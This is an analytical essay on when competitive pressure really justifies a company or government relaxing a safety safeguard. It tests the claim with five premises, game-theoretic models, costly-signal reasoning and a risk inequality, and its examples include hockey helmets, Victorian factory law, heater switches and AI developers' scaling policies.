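# Competitive necessity as a reason to relax safety commitments, and how to test it

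## The argument and what it has to show

The necessity-of-competition argument is the claim that a company, agency or government has to weaken or drop a safeguard because its rivals will not adopt it. An ice hockey player gave a version of it to *Newsweek* in 1969, shortly after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a blow with a stick. The player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't." He added that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. The economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) opens with this report and studies either-or choices in which each person's choice affects the others.

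The same reasoning appears wherever a precaution is a burden and a competitor can skip it, including in drug testing, aircraft design, banking, social media, arms control and AI development. A safeguard here means any test, limit, delay or design feature that lowers the risk of harm but burdens whoever adopts it, and the claimant is whoever argues for relaxing it. Some claimants face a real dilemma, because they would prefer that everyone keep the safeguard but lose if they are the only ones who keep it. Others use the argument as a pretext. They would drop the safeguard even if rivals kept it, and they prefer that nobody be bound by it. Both make the same argument, so it helps to spell out what it commits them to.

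### The five premises

A claimant who wants to justify dropping a safeguard for the public's sake needs all of the following:

1. Keeping the safeguard costs the claimant real competitive ground.
2. Rivals will not match it.
3. The lost ground matters for public safety and not only for profit.
4. No milder remedy exists. That rules out a common rule (an enforceable requirement that binds the claimant and its relevant rivals alike), a conditional commitment (a promise to keep or restore the safeguard if rivals do the same) and a partial or temporary relaxation.
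5. The relaxation goes no further than the competitive pressure requires.

The argument needs all five premises to hold, which is harder to show than it looks. If each premise had a four-in-five chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all five held would be 0.8⁵, or about one in three. Real premises are not independent (rivals who refuse a safeguard will probably also resist a rule that imposes it), so the figure only illustrates that five premises can each be likely while it remains unlikely that all of them are true.

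The argument first has to show that the safeguard would put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. The disadvantage may be negligible, because the safeguard is cheap, buyers will pay for it, or coming second does little damage. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list ways careful development can set an AI company back: spending on testing, weaker performance, lucrative products it declines to build, and losing the advantage of being first. But they concede that being first may not be an advantage, since a company that enters a market late can borrow from the front-runner's research and knows more about the customers and regulations. Their analysis assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and they call it a study of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also ask why drug companies, which gain a great deal from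 reaching the market early, do not race each other to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces make those companies bear more of the cost of their failures. So the existence of competition is not enough to establish a competitive disadvantage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), though otherwise much concerned with competitive pressure, also cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, and that anyone who says it does in a given setting has to establish it there.

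The claim that rivals will not match a safeguard is a forecast of what they would do if the claimant kept its commitment. It is wrong if they already have an equivalent safeguard, if the law is about to require one, or if they would follow a lead. When the AI company Anthropic (2026) explained why it would no longer promise certain safeguards on its own, it also reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023. This shows that rivals may follow one part of a policy even if they will not follow another. It doesn't refute the premise, since copying a framework is much easier than copying a pause in development.

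The forecast is also hard to make from the outside. Schelling points out that drivers can count the cars with snow tires but can't see which ones carry tow chains in the trunk. A claimant may likewise conclude that safeguards it cannot see do not exist. Announcements don't help much either. After Green's injury, his teammate Don Awrey declared that he would wear a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling remarks that Boston's television viewers knew he did not.

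Rivals also respond to the claimant's own conduct. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development based partly on what their opponent had done before, and they leaned toward the unsafe option when they were behind. Companies may behave very differently from participants in a laboratory game, but if they behave at all like this, a claimant that relaxes its commitments first helps to produce the behavior it complains of. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a crucial reason not to race to build artificial general intelligence is that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. In the mathematical model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm can even benefit from pausing alone, because its rival also wants to avoid a disaster.

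### Private and public necessity

The argument most easily slides from private necessity to public necessity in its premise about public safety. Private necessity means that keeping the safeguard when competitors don't would seriously damage the claimant. Public necessity means that doing so would leave the world at greater risk than dropping the safeguard.

A hypothetical company sells 100,000 electric heaters a year, each with a switch that cuts the power if the heater tips over. Its rivals charge less for heaters that lack the switch but are otherwise just as safe. If the company keeps the switch, it will lose a fifth of its sales, which may well mean closing a factory. But 80,000 households will still get a heater with the switch, while 20,000 will buy one without it from a rival. If the company removes the switch, all 100,000 will go without. Keeping it therefore protects 80,000 households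 better and leaves the other 20,000 no worse off. The company has a private necessity to remove the switch, possibly a grave one, but no public necessity.

The 20,000 would be safer if every manufacturer fitted the switch, but dropping the switch does not make that more likely, so comparing the outcome with that world confuses the matter.

To show public necessity, the company would have to add a further fact, such as that its rivals' heaters also have faulty wiring, so the customers it loses would be in danger, or that the lost sales would have paid for fire research the whole industry uses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives both kinds of reason. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on, the least careful companies would set the field's pace and the more careful ones would no longer be in a position to study safety. Anthropic adds that this situation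 "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. The replacement claim is that a less careful rival would fill the place of a claimant that held back. Whether it holds depends on how much more dangerous the rival is and how much of that place it would fill.

Futility is a weaker claim that falls in between. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping the training of AI models "wouldn't actually help anyone," as Futurism reported. Taken literally, that means a pause would do no good, whereas public necessity requires that a pause would do harm. Futility might still be a decent reason to give up a burdensome safeguard, but it needs its own evidence, and in the heater case it is plainly false.

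A whole industry's wish to be bound also doesn't settle whether it should be. Askell and colleagues use the example of a price war. Every firm would be better off if all of them kept their prices up, so the firms have a real collective action problem, but their customers benefit from the lower prices.

Business ethics has a parallel distinction. *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* (1991) proposes five conditions under which other people's bad conduct can justify one's own. One concerns unavoidable harm to the person who refrains, and another concerns harm to other people that would result from refraining. The article illustrates the latter with the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe, whose members often argued that their complicity prevented something worse. It accepts the moral logic of that argument but observes that events usually proved it wrong in fact, so an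 argument from public necessity can be valid in form and still fail on the evidence, with terrible consequences.

### Milder remedies, and how far to go

In 1864 H. A. Bruce moved a bill in the British Parliament to extend the Factory Acts, which limited children's working hours, to the potteries and five other trades. *Bill 55 Second Reading*, the UK Parliament's record of the debate, includes a petition from the pottery employers. They agreed that the work stunted children's growth and kept them ignorant, but said that no agreement among manufacturers could prevent this because only some of them would join. This is the argument from competitive necessity, but the employers followed it by asking the government for a commission to look for a remedy, while another claimant might have asked to be left alone.

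A claimant who never asks for a common rule, or who lobbies against one, will have trouble showing that no milder remedy exists. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund accept that Anthropic faces a real collective action problem, but argue that by its own logic the company should be pushing harder for regulation. They also think it could have promised more on its own with little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of capability.

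A common rule does not always have to cover everybody. For a group of *n* people, Schelling defines *k* as the size of the smallest coalition whose members gain by restraining themselves, compared with a world where nobody does, even though everyone outside the coalition carries on as before. If *k* equals *n*, only an agreement that includes everyone is worth signing. If *k* is smaller, a partial coalition benefits its members, although they resent the outsiders, who do better still. Ships that want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to spread the cost. Whalers are in a worse position, because enough unrestrained boats can wipe out whatever the restrained ones hoped to gain. A claimant who says that a safeguard is pointless unless everyone has it is asserting that *k* equals *n*. This is true for some hazards but not others, and the claimant should be able to explain why its own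 case is more like whaling than like the lighthouse.

Partial and temporary relaxations are often available too, and Bruce's bill had several. For the first thirty months, employers could treat twelve-year-olds as "young persons," a category for older workers. Earthenware makers had eighteen months before they had to comply with the ban on eating meals where manufacturing took place. Bruce presented these exceptions as a way to ease the transition.

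The argument also has to show that the relaxation goes no further than necessary. A claimant fails this requirement if it drops parts of a safeguard that were not losing it customers, relaxes in markets where it has no rivals, or keeps the relaxation after the competitive pressure has gone. If the heater company faces cheap competition only for its smallest model, it has no case for taking the switch out of the others. Hockey again provides an example of a narrow exemption, though this one catered to veterans' habits more than to competition. *Helmet Holdouts* (Barry, 2019) recounts that the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players in 1979 and let those with earlier professional contracts sign a waiver. The exemption shrank as these players retired, and the last player without a helmet left the league in 1997.

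### Three arguments that resemble this one

Claimants often mix the argument from competitive necessity with claims that the safeguard never worked, that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, or that it has become unlawful or technically impossible. Any of these may be a good reason to drop a safeguard, but none depends on what rivals do. To separate them from competitive necessity, one can ask whether the claimant would still want to drop the safeguard if every rival adopted it tomorrow.

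The *Newsweek* players had several motives, and the question sorts them quite well. Some believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and some feared ridicule; both worries mostly vanish once everyone wears one. The star forward Bobby Hull cited vanity, which would remain. Among the later holdouts, Ron Duguay told Barry that he disliked the feel of a helmet and liked his hair. Harold Snepsts and Brad Marsh said that protective headgear had made the game more dangerous because opponents grew careless with their sticks and elbows. That is a version of "it never worked," which should be checked against injury records because it doesn't depend on what rivals would do.

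The complaint about cost needs more care, because losing customers is also a cost. If the parts and labor for the tip-over switch cost more than the fires it prevents, it is a bad safeguard, even if every manufacturer fits it. The lost fifth of sales doesn't belong in that comparison, because rivals gain roughly what the company loses, and the loss disappears under a common rule. A claimant who adds lost sales to parts and labor overstates the safeguard's cost to society.

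One way to test a claim that something is impossible is to look for someone who already does it. Opponents of the 1864 bill said that the potteries could not find enough children if hours were shortened, and that the works were too scattered for anyone to enforce the law. Bruce answered that potteries in Glasgow and Newcastle already used machines for some of the children's work, and that the cotton and woollen districts were just as scattered but enforcement there had caused no trouble.

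Anthropic's explanation of its 2026 policy is a recent example that mixes competition with other reasons. It cites tests too ambiguous to show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that are very hard for one company to meet alone, including a security standard that a report by the research organization RAND calls "currently not possible." The tests would still be ambiguous if every competitor made the same commitments. Meeting a security standard that nobody can reach is first a problem of engineering, and perhaps of government help, and only then a problem of competition. The five premises apply only to the remaining part of the explanation, which is about rivals.

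### Some vocabulary from game theory

Game theory studies situations in which the result depends on the choices of several parties, each trying to anticipate the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* contrasts it with decision theory, which treats whatever happens to a person as a move by nature. Decision theory fits a company deciding whether to insure against floods, while game theory fits one deciding whether to keep a safeguard that its competitors may drop.

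The players are the parties whose choices matter. A payoff is how good an outcome is for a player by that player's own standards, which can include safety or reputation as well as money. Payoffs often don't need exact numbers. In EconPort's classroom exercise *Hockey Helmet Rules Game*, the players can't calculate their payoffs and only rank the possible outcomes from best to worst.

A best response is the choice that serves a player best given what the others do, while a dominant strategy serves the player best whatever the others do. "We have to drop it because they won't keep it" is strictly a claim about a best response, and it leaves open what the claimant would do if the others did keep it. Askell and colleagues deliberately use a looser definition of a collective action problem, based on what each party expects the others to do. An older definition required that holding back be worse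 whatever the others did.

Someone whose dominant strategy is to drop the safeguard can still be sincere in claiming competitive necessity. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by dropping the safeguard whatever the other does, yet both prefer that both keep it. Such a player would break an unenforced agreement but vote for an enforced one. Hockey players seem to have been in roughly that position. According to a 2005 column in the Taipei Times, they skated without helmets when left to themselves but almost always favored a helmet rule in secret ballots. The claim of necessity is a pretext when the person making it would prefer that nobody be bound by the rule.

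An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the standard version, the Nash equilibrium, in nearly the same terms. An equilibrium may be bad for everyone in it, and it can change. According to Barry, about 70 percent of the league's players already wore helmets by the season before the 1979 rule, so going without one can hardly have been everyone's dominant strategy by then. The league repealed the rule for the 1992–93 and 1993–94 seasons. If playing without a helmet still gave a decisive edge, players across the league should have taken theirs off, but only one player went without in the second of those seasons. Perhaps players who had grown up with helmets no longer found them a handicap, or perhaps the handicap had always been smaller than players had thought.

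## Which game is being played: tests from payoffs and conduct

Outsiders can't see what a claimant really wants, but they can often work out how it ranks a few outcomes and then check whether it behaves as a company with that ranking would. With one claimant and one rival, there are four outcomes: both keep the safeguard, both drop it, only the claimant drops it, or only the rival does.

### Five games

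The table shows five ways to rank these outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Each cell gives the claimant's rank first and the rival's second.

| Game | Claimant's choice | Rival keeps | Rival drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Keep | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| | Drop | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Assurance game | Keep | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| | Drop | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Deadlock | Keep | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| | Drop | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |
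| Chicken | Keep | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| | Drop | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Harmony | Keep | 4, 4 | 3, 2 |
| | Drop | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) retells the story of two suspects that gives the prisoner's dilemma its name. If neither suspect informs on the other, both get a light sentence on a minor charge. If only one informs, that suspect goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get a moderate sentence. Both therefore inform and end up worse off than if they had kept quiet.

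In the assurance game, or stag hunt, hunters have surrounded a stag. They eat well if they all hold their positions, but the stag escapes if one of them runs off after a rabbit. Since no hunter prefers the rabbit to the stag, a hunter leaves only out of fear that another is about to.

In chicken, two drivers speed toward each other down the middle of a road. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves they crash. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* points out that players rank the outcomes as they do in the prisoner's dilemma, except that the two worst are swapped. This reverses the best response to a player who won't cooperate, so a driver who expects the other to hold course should swerve.

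Deadlock and harmony get less attention because their outcomes are easy to explain. In deadlock the two sides have no common interest, as when two superpowers both prefer an arms race to arms control. In harmony neither side is tempted to cheat. Oye's example is trade as seen by an economist who thinks open markets are best for a country even if its trading partners close theirs.

The same safeguard can produce several of these games. For example, the heater company and a single rival would be in a prisoner's dilemma with the following payoffs. Each earns $10 million a year when both fit the tip-over switch. If only one drops it, that company earns $12 million and the other earns $6 million. If both drop it, each earns $8 million, because the fires put some buyers off electric heaters altogether.

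Suppose that if both companies dropped the switch, there would be enough fires to force a recall, costing each company another $3 million. Each would then earn $5 million, less than the $6 million from being the only one to keep the switch, and the game becomes chicken. Suppose instead that there is no recall, but a retail chain refuses heaters without the switch as long as another maker offers them with it. A company that dropped the switch alone might then earn only $9 million, which makes it an assurance game. If buyers never hear about the fires, so that both companies would earn $11 million without the switch, the game is deadlock. A finance department could estimate all of these figures, and a regulator could ask to see them.

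### Three questions

Three questions about the claimant's ranking are enough to tell the five games apart:

1. If the rival drops the safeguard, is the claimant better off dropping it too?
2. Does the claimant prefer an outcome where everyone keeps it to one where everyone drops it?
3. If the rival keeps it, would the claimant keep it?

| Game | Drop if the rival drops? | Prefer all keep to all drop? | Keep if the rival keeps? | What follows |
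|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes | No | Genuine dilemma, needs enforcement |
| Assurance game | Yes | Yes | Yes | Genuine dilemma, verification may do |
| Deadlock | Yes | No | No | Pretext |
| Chicken | No | Yes | No | Argument fails |
| Harmony | No | Yes | Yes | Argument fails |

In chicken and harmony, the argument from competitive necessity fails because the claimant does better by keeping the safeguard even after the rival has dropped it. A claimant in a game of chicken may still have a reason to make the argument. Oye notes that when chicken is repeated, a driver may refuse to swerve today to frighten the other into swerving tomorrow. Similarly, a company that vows to match its rival's every cut to safeguards may be hoping that the rival backs down, which could be shrewd bargaining but doesn't make the cuts necessary.

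A claimant may also be describing a game of chicken if it predicts disaster when everyone drops the safeguard but says it has to drop its own. The game is chicken if the disaster would be worse for the claimant than falling behind. To defend its claim of necessity, the claimant has to explain why falling behind would be worse than the disaster, or why keeping its own safeguard would do nothing to prevent the disaster.

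Deadlock is the hardest game to recognize from outside because everyone drops the safeguard, just as they do in a prisoner's dilemma. Wagner, in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. Oye draws on this to advise analysts who see a conflict to "think Deadlock" before asking why the parties missed a common interest. The advice concerns states and doesn't establish how often companies are in deadlock. But it is a sensible reason to expect a claimant who says everyone would prefer to keep the safeguard to show that at least the claimant would.

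Some claimants fit none of the five games. A company may want to match whatever its rival does but prefer that both drop the safeguard. It would keep the safeguard if the rival did, so its argument isn't quite a pretext, but it has no reason to want a common rule and will probably resist one.

The rival's ranking of the outcomes matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant in which dropping the safeguard is a dominant strategy for only one player. The other would keep the safeguard if its opponent did, but it predicts that the opponent will drop it and so drops it as well. Verification won't help this claimant, because it would only confirm that the rival drops the safeguard. And if the rival prefers that nobody be bound, no voluntary agreement can benefit both, so the claimant can be sincere and still have nobody to make a deal with, and only an outside authority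 could impose the rule.

### How much trust is enough

Verification helps in an assurance game because it raises the claimant's confidence that the rival will keep the safeguard. Askell and colleagues give a condition for when confidence is high enough. If *p* is the probability that the rival keeps the safeguard, the claimant should keep it when

*p* × (both keep) + (1 − *p*) × (keep alone) > *p* × (drop alone) + (1 − *p*) × (both drop).

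Suppose the ranks in the first table are treated as amounts, and *p* is the probability that the rival keeps its safeguard. In the assurance game, keeping the safeguard yields more than dropping it when 4*p* + (1 − *p*) > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which holds whenever *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, keeping it yields 1 + 2*p* and dropping it yields 2 + 2*p*, so keeping it always yields 1 less, however trustworthy the rival is. In chicken, the claimant should keep it only when *p* is below one half, so greater trust in the rival makes restraint less likely.

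Askell and colleagues derive from this condition five factors that make cooperation more likely, except in games like chicken. Companies are more likely to develop AI responsibly if they expect others to do so (high trust), gain more when everyone does (shared upside), lose less by doing it alone (low exposure), gain less by being the only one to cut corners (low advantage), and expect a worse result when everyone cuts corners (shared downside). Small changes in these factors can matter a good deal. In the assurance game above, raising the payoff for keeping the safeguard alone from 1 to 1.5 lowers the confidence a claimant needs from one half to one third.

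Liability and fines reduce the advantage of cutting corners, and customers who pay extra for safe products reduce what a careful company loses if its rivals cut corners. Close competition for the lead increases the pressure to cut corners, because a small gain in speed can change who is ahead. A company that visibly trusts its rivals less also gives them reason to trust it less. Some collective action problems arise from mistakes about the payoffs, and correcting those mistakes may be enough to solve them.

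Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the model has limits. Real companies invest in safety to varying degrees rather than simply cooperating or defecting. They may underinvest without meaning to, and it may be impossible to tell whether they have kept an agreement.

A comparison of two American schemes for industry self-regulation suggests that enforcement helps. Askell and colleagues report that observers generally rate the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants, as more successful than Responsible Care, a chemical industry program. A possible reason is that the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the program and impose meaningful sanctions. Two schemes in such different industries can't establish that enforcement explains the difference, but the result is what one would expect if the companies were in a prisoner's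 dilemma.

### When the game repeats

The analysis so far assumes that each side chooses only once. Companies usually face the same choice with every product or every year, so a rival can respond to a company's earlier choice. This can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma where no authority enforces it.

Suppose each company keeps the safeguard until the other drops it, and then drops it forever. Let δ be the weight a company puts on the next round compared with this one, so that δ = 0.9 means a dollar next round is worth 90 cents now. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a company that keeps the safeguard earns 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A company that drops it earns 4 now and 2 in every later round, worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

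δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2.

The numerator is what a company gains by cheating once, and the denominator is the difference between its payoff from cheating successfully and its payoff under retaliation. John Nash described this strategy around 1950, in comments on a draft report about the first prisoner's dilemma experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Nash also saw that a fixed chance of the game ending has the same effect as impatience.

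Price-fixing works by the same mechanism. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives the same threshold of one half for two firms that keep prices high by threatening a price war. It also shows that if δ reflects only the interest rate, collusion survives any rate up to 100 percent per round. So ordinary impatience is unlikely to break up mutual restraint between two companies, and secrecy and the prospect of a final prize are greater threats to it.

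If cheating is secret and the rival needs *T* rounds to notice and respond, the cheater earns 4 in each of them, and the threshold rises to (1/2)^(1/*T*), which is 0.84 for four rounds and 0.94 for twelve. Ivaldi and colleagues get the same formula for firms that can't answer a price cut until *T* periods have passed. They also consider a market where a firm that sells nothing can't tell whether its rival has undercut it or demand has vanished. The firms have to start a price war in either case, since otherwise a firm could undercut its rival without being punished, and they limit the damage by making the price wars temporary. If demand vanishes more than half the time, even the threat of a permanent price war can't keep prices high. A similar problem arises when a rival's product fails and outsiders can't tell whether the company skipped a test or was unlucky.

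Restraint is harder to sustain when a final prize could end the competition. If both sides know which round is the last, neither has a reason to hold back in it. Neither can then threaten to retaliate in the last round for what happens in the one before, so the reason to hold back disappears there too, and likewise in every earlier round. Oye thinks this matters little between governments, which seldom know when the last round will come, but an uncertain ending also weakens restraint. In another model by Ivaldi and colleagues, each round carries a probability ρ of a breakthrough that lets one firm drive the other out of the market. The minimum discount factor needed to sustain restraint becomes 1/(2(1 − ρ)), which is 0.625 when ρ is 0.2 and 0.83 when ρ is 0.4. At ρ = 0.5 it reaches 1, which no company that discounts the future at all can meet.

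The size of the prize makes no difference in that model, because a firm that cheats on prices is no more likely to make the breakthrough. Dropping a safeguard that slows development may well improve a company's chances of winning, and then the size of the prize matters a lot. If the head start from one round of cheating is worth 10 instead of 4, the threshold rises to (10 − 3)/(10 − 2), or seven eighths. If the prize ends the competition for good, rivals may be unable to retaliate. Anyone who appeals to such a race should therefore give evidence that it has a finish line. Askell and colleagues consider the case for a finish line in AI speculative and warn that companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, which would leave many later rounds for retaliation.

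### What to look for in conduct

The three questions are about preferences, and a claimant can give whatever answers are convenient. Its conduct is better evidence, provided that a claimant using necessity as a pretext would lose a lot by behaving the same way. Game theorists call such conduct a costly signal, and they call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it.

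A claimant in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game would gain from a common rule, so its support for one is evidence for its claim, but very little evidence if the rule is unlikely to pass. The heater company in deadlock, for example, would lose $1 million a year under a rule that made switches compulsory. If a public endorsement earns it $50,000 a year in goodwill, it profits from endorsing the rule unless its support raises the chance of passage by more than five percentage points. An endorsement won't raise a hopeless bill's chances that much, so sincere and pretextual companies will both give one.

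Suppose an observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or pretextual, and that 90 percent of sincere companies would endorse the bill. If 80 percent of pretextual companies would too, an endorsement raises the probability of sincerity only from 50 to 53 percent. If the bill is close to passing, so that just 20 percent of pretextual companies dare to endorse it, the probability rises to 82 percent. An endorsement is therefore better evidence of sincerity if it backs a specific text with dates and penalties, continues as the vote gets closer, and matches what the company's lobbyists ask for in private. The secret ballots described in the Taipei Times are good evidence of what hockey players wanted because players couldn't win approval with a vote that nobody saw.

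A company can also make a conditional commitment that it will probably never have to keep, such as a promise to restore a safeguard once every competitor in the world has done so. If the company names the rivals that count, specifies what they must do, and lets someone else judge whether they have done it, it takes on some risk of having to keep the promise, and so the promise gives outsiders some information. Oye observes that the United States and the Soviet Union had markedly different definitions of what would violate their Basic Principles Agreement, which makes it hard to answer cooperation with cooperation. Askell and colleagues mention OpenAI's 2018 conditional promise to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Without an agreed test for "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious",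 OpenAI has a lot of room to decide that no rival qualifies.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the claimant would be tempted to break even a well-drafted promise, so it needs to make breaking it expensive. Oye borrows the idea of a hostage from the economist Oliver Williamson. A firm that has paid for specialized tools and training has less to gain by leaving an agreement, because they lose their value if it collapses, unlike ordinary trucks, which can be used for other work. The heater company could buy machinery useful only for fitting switches, or sign a contract to pay its customers if it ever leaves the switch out.

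But hostages can also make a company more vulnerable. A government that stations troops on an ally's border reassures the ally but also has more to lose if the ally lets it down. So a company's failure to send a very expensive signal proves little, especially if the company is small and might not survive being let down.

Paying for verification is usually cheaper, and we can estimate roughly how much a sincere claimant should be willing to spend on it. Askell and colleagues argue that companies should invest in cooperation to the extent that doing so makes them more likely to get the gains from it. In the heater company's prisoner's dilemma, that gain is $2 million a year. If inspections would cost $200,000 and raise the chance of lasting cooperation by 30 percentage points, they are worth about $600,000 to the company. A claimant that calls the dilemma ruinous but refuses to pay for inspections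 either doesn't believe its own figures or has some other objection, which it should be able to state.

Whether a claimant restores the safeguard when the pressure ends is also informative. This test works better when the claimant can no longer gain ground on anyone by leaving the safeguard out, perhaps because its main competitor has closed. If rivals have merely brought their own safeguards back, a claimant in a prisoner's dilemma is still tempted to go without. Even when there is no more ground to gain, a claimant may fail to restore the safeguard for other reasons. Organizations find it easier to stick to one policy than to adjust to what others do, and Oye notes that arms suppliers and defense planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when a rival has given them reason to.

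### How the tests can mislead

A company may support a common rule in order to hurt its competitors. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, analyze a market with one dominant firm and many small ones, and observe that a mandatory product standard may exclude the small firms at almost no cost to the dominant one. Suppose a safety rule adds $1 to the cost of each heater a big company makes and $6 to each one its small competitors make, because they spread the cost of testing over fewer sales. The small companies cut production and the price rises. If it rises by $3, the big company earns $2 more on every heater it sells.

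The strategy is generally profitable when it raises the price at which the dominant firm can sell its original output by more than it raises that firm's average cost. This is most likely when customers have few alternatives. Under some conditions, an industry that is hard to enter can even profit from a rule that raises every firm's costs equally.

Support for a rule is evidence against deadlock, but it doesn't establish that the claimant is in a genuine dilemma. Askell and colleagues recount that Microsoft called for regulation that would make companies invest in reducing the risks of facial recognition. A company in a genuine dilemma would do that, but so might one that wanted to burden smaller competitors. One check is whether the claimant would accept a version of the rule that helps small firms with the cost of compliance. Another is whether its arguments are consistent, because a company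 that can meet the standard for next to nothing will have trouble explaining why it would be ruined by keeping the safeguard when its competitors don't. A selfish motive also doesn't make the rule a bad one. Salop and Scheffman show that higher costs usually hurt consumers, but that consumers can benefit if the measure makes the product valuable enough to them.

It would also be a mistake to read every objection to a rule as a sign of pretext. Askell and colleagues point out that badly designed regulation can discourage innovation and even increase risk, and that national rules may just encourage AI companies to move elsewhere. Companies that all want some rule can also disagree about its terms. According to the reader's notes in adambrown.info's *oye explaining cooperation under anarchy*, Fearon argued in 1998 that games like the prisoner's dilemma show how parties might enforce a deal but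 not how they settle on one, and that parties who expect a long future together may hold out for better terms. A sincere company may therefore oppose one bill after another for years. It should still be able to describe a rule it would accept, and its amendments should improve the rule, not just delay it.

Two-player tables are least reliable when there are many rivals. In the price-fixing model of Ivaldi and colleagues, the threshold for *n* firms is 1 − 1/*n*, so it rises from one half with two firms to two thirds with three and nine tenths with ten. This formula assumes that a cheater can capture the whole market with a tiny price cut, which dropping a safeguard would rarely achieve. But Oye gives broader reasons to expect cooperation to become harder as numbers grow. Common interests are harder to identify, and it is more likely that at least one party is reckless or unable to control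 its own organization. Retaliation is also harder to target. If twenty prisoners have agreed to stay silent and one talks, the others can punish the informer only by talking too, which hurts everyone who kept the agreement. A body that can penalize violators individually avoids this problem, but creating one also takes cooperation.

With many companies, the answer to "what if the rival drops it?" also depends on how many rivals do. Schelling describes cases in which the advantage of staying out of a coalition grows as more people join, and others in which it shrinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds a voting example in which a supporter who knows how everyone else will act should vote if that vote decides the result, but stay home if the side is sure to win or sure to lose. A claimant may likewise be better off keeping the safeguard when most of the market does and dropping it when most of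 the market doesn't. The claimant should therefore say how many rivals, with what market share, would have to drop the safeguard before it had to follow. If a heater company would lose serious business only when half the industry left out the switch, one discount brand without it is no reason to follow.

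## When falling behind raises the total risk

Claimants who want to show a public necessity usually argue that a less careful rival would replace them. A philosophy teacher sums up the usual version of this replacement claim as "if we don't build it, then they will" in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong.

Jonathan Glover's essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) examines a simpler, related claim, "if I don't, someone else will." The essay treats this as a serious point about consequences, because refusing prevents nothing if a substitute would do exactly the same thing. But Glover rejected the idea that a contribution doesn't count because it is too small to notice. In his example, a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but all of them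 go hungry. So a company can't dismiss its part in a danger just because many others contribute to it.

The replacement claim is stronger than "someone else will" because it also requires that the substitute do worse. A simple inequality shows how much worse the substitute has to be.

### The claim as an inequality

Suppose either the claimant or its rival will end up in the lead, and the chance of a disaster depends on which one leads. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the claimant leads if it keeps the safeguard, and *p*₀ the probability that it leads if it drops the safeguard. The chance of disaster is *h*ₛ if the claimant leads with the safeguard, *h*₀ if it leads without it, and *h*ᵣ if the rival leads.

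The total risk is then

- *p*₁ × *h*ₛ + (1 − *p*₁) × *h*ᵣ if the claimant keeps the safeguard
- *p*₀ × *h*₀ + (1 − *p*₀) × *h*ᵣ if it drops it

Subtracting one from the other and collecting terms, dropping the safeguard lowers the total risk only if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × (*h*ᵣ − *h*₀) > *p*₁ × (*h*₀ − *h*ₛ).

The left side is the reduction in risk from making the claimant more likely to lead, since it is supposedly safer than the rival even without the safeguard. The right side is the added risk in cases where the claimant would have led anyway and now leads with less protection.

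In the following example, the chance of disaster is 10 percent if the rival leads.

| Claimant's choice | Chance that it leads | Chance of disaster if it leads | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the safeguard | 30% | 2% | 7.6% |
| Drop it, *h*₀ = 0.05 | 50% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Drop it, *h*₀ = 0.06 | 50% | 6% | 8.0% |

Dropping the safeguard lowers the total risk very slightly if the claimant's own danger rises to 5 percent, and increases it if that danger rises to 6 percent. The break-even point is 5.2 percent. Even at 5 percent, the total risk would go up if dropping the safeguard raised the claimant's chance of leading to 47 percent instead of 50.

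The calculation so far assumes that the rival does not react. Suppose instead that once the claimant drops its safeguard, the rival relaxes too, and its danger rises by *d*. The rival leads half the time, so this adds *d*/2 to the total risk. Without that reaction, dropping the safeguard lowered the total risk by only 0.001. Dropping it therefore raises the total risk if *d* is above 0.002, meaning that the rival's danger goes from 10 percent to anything over 10.2 percent.

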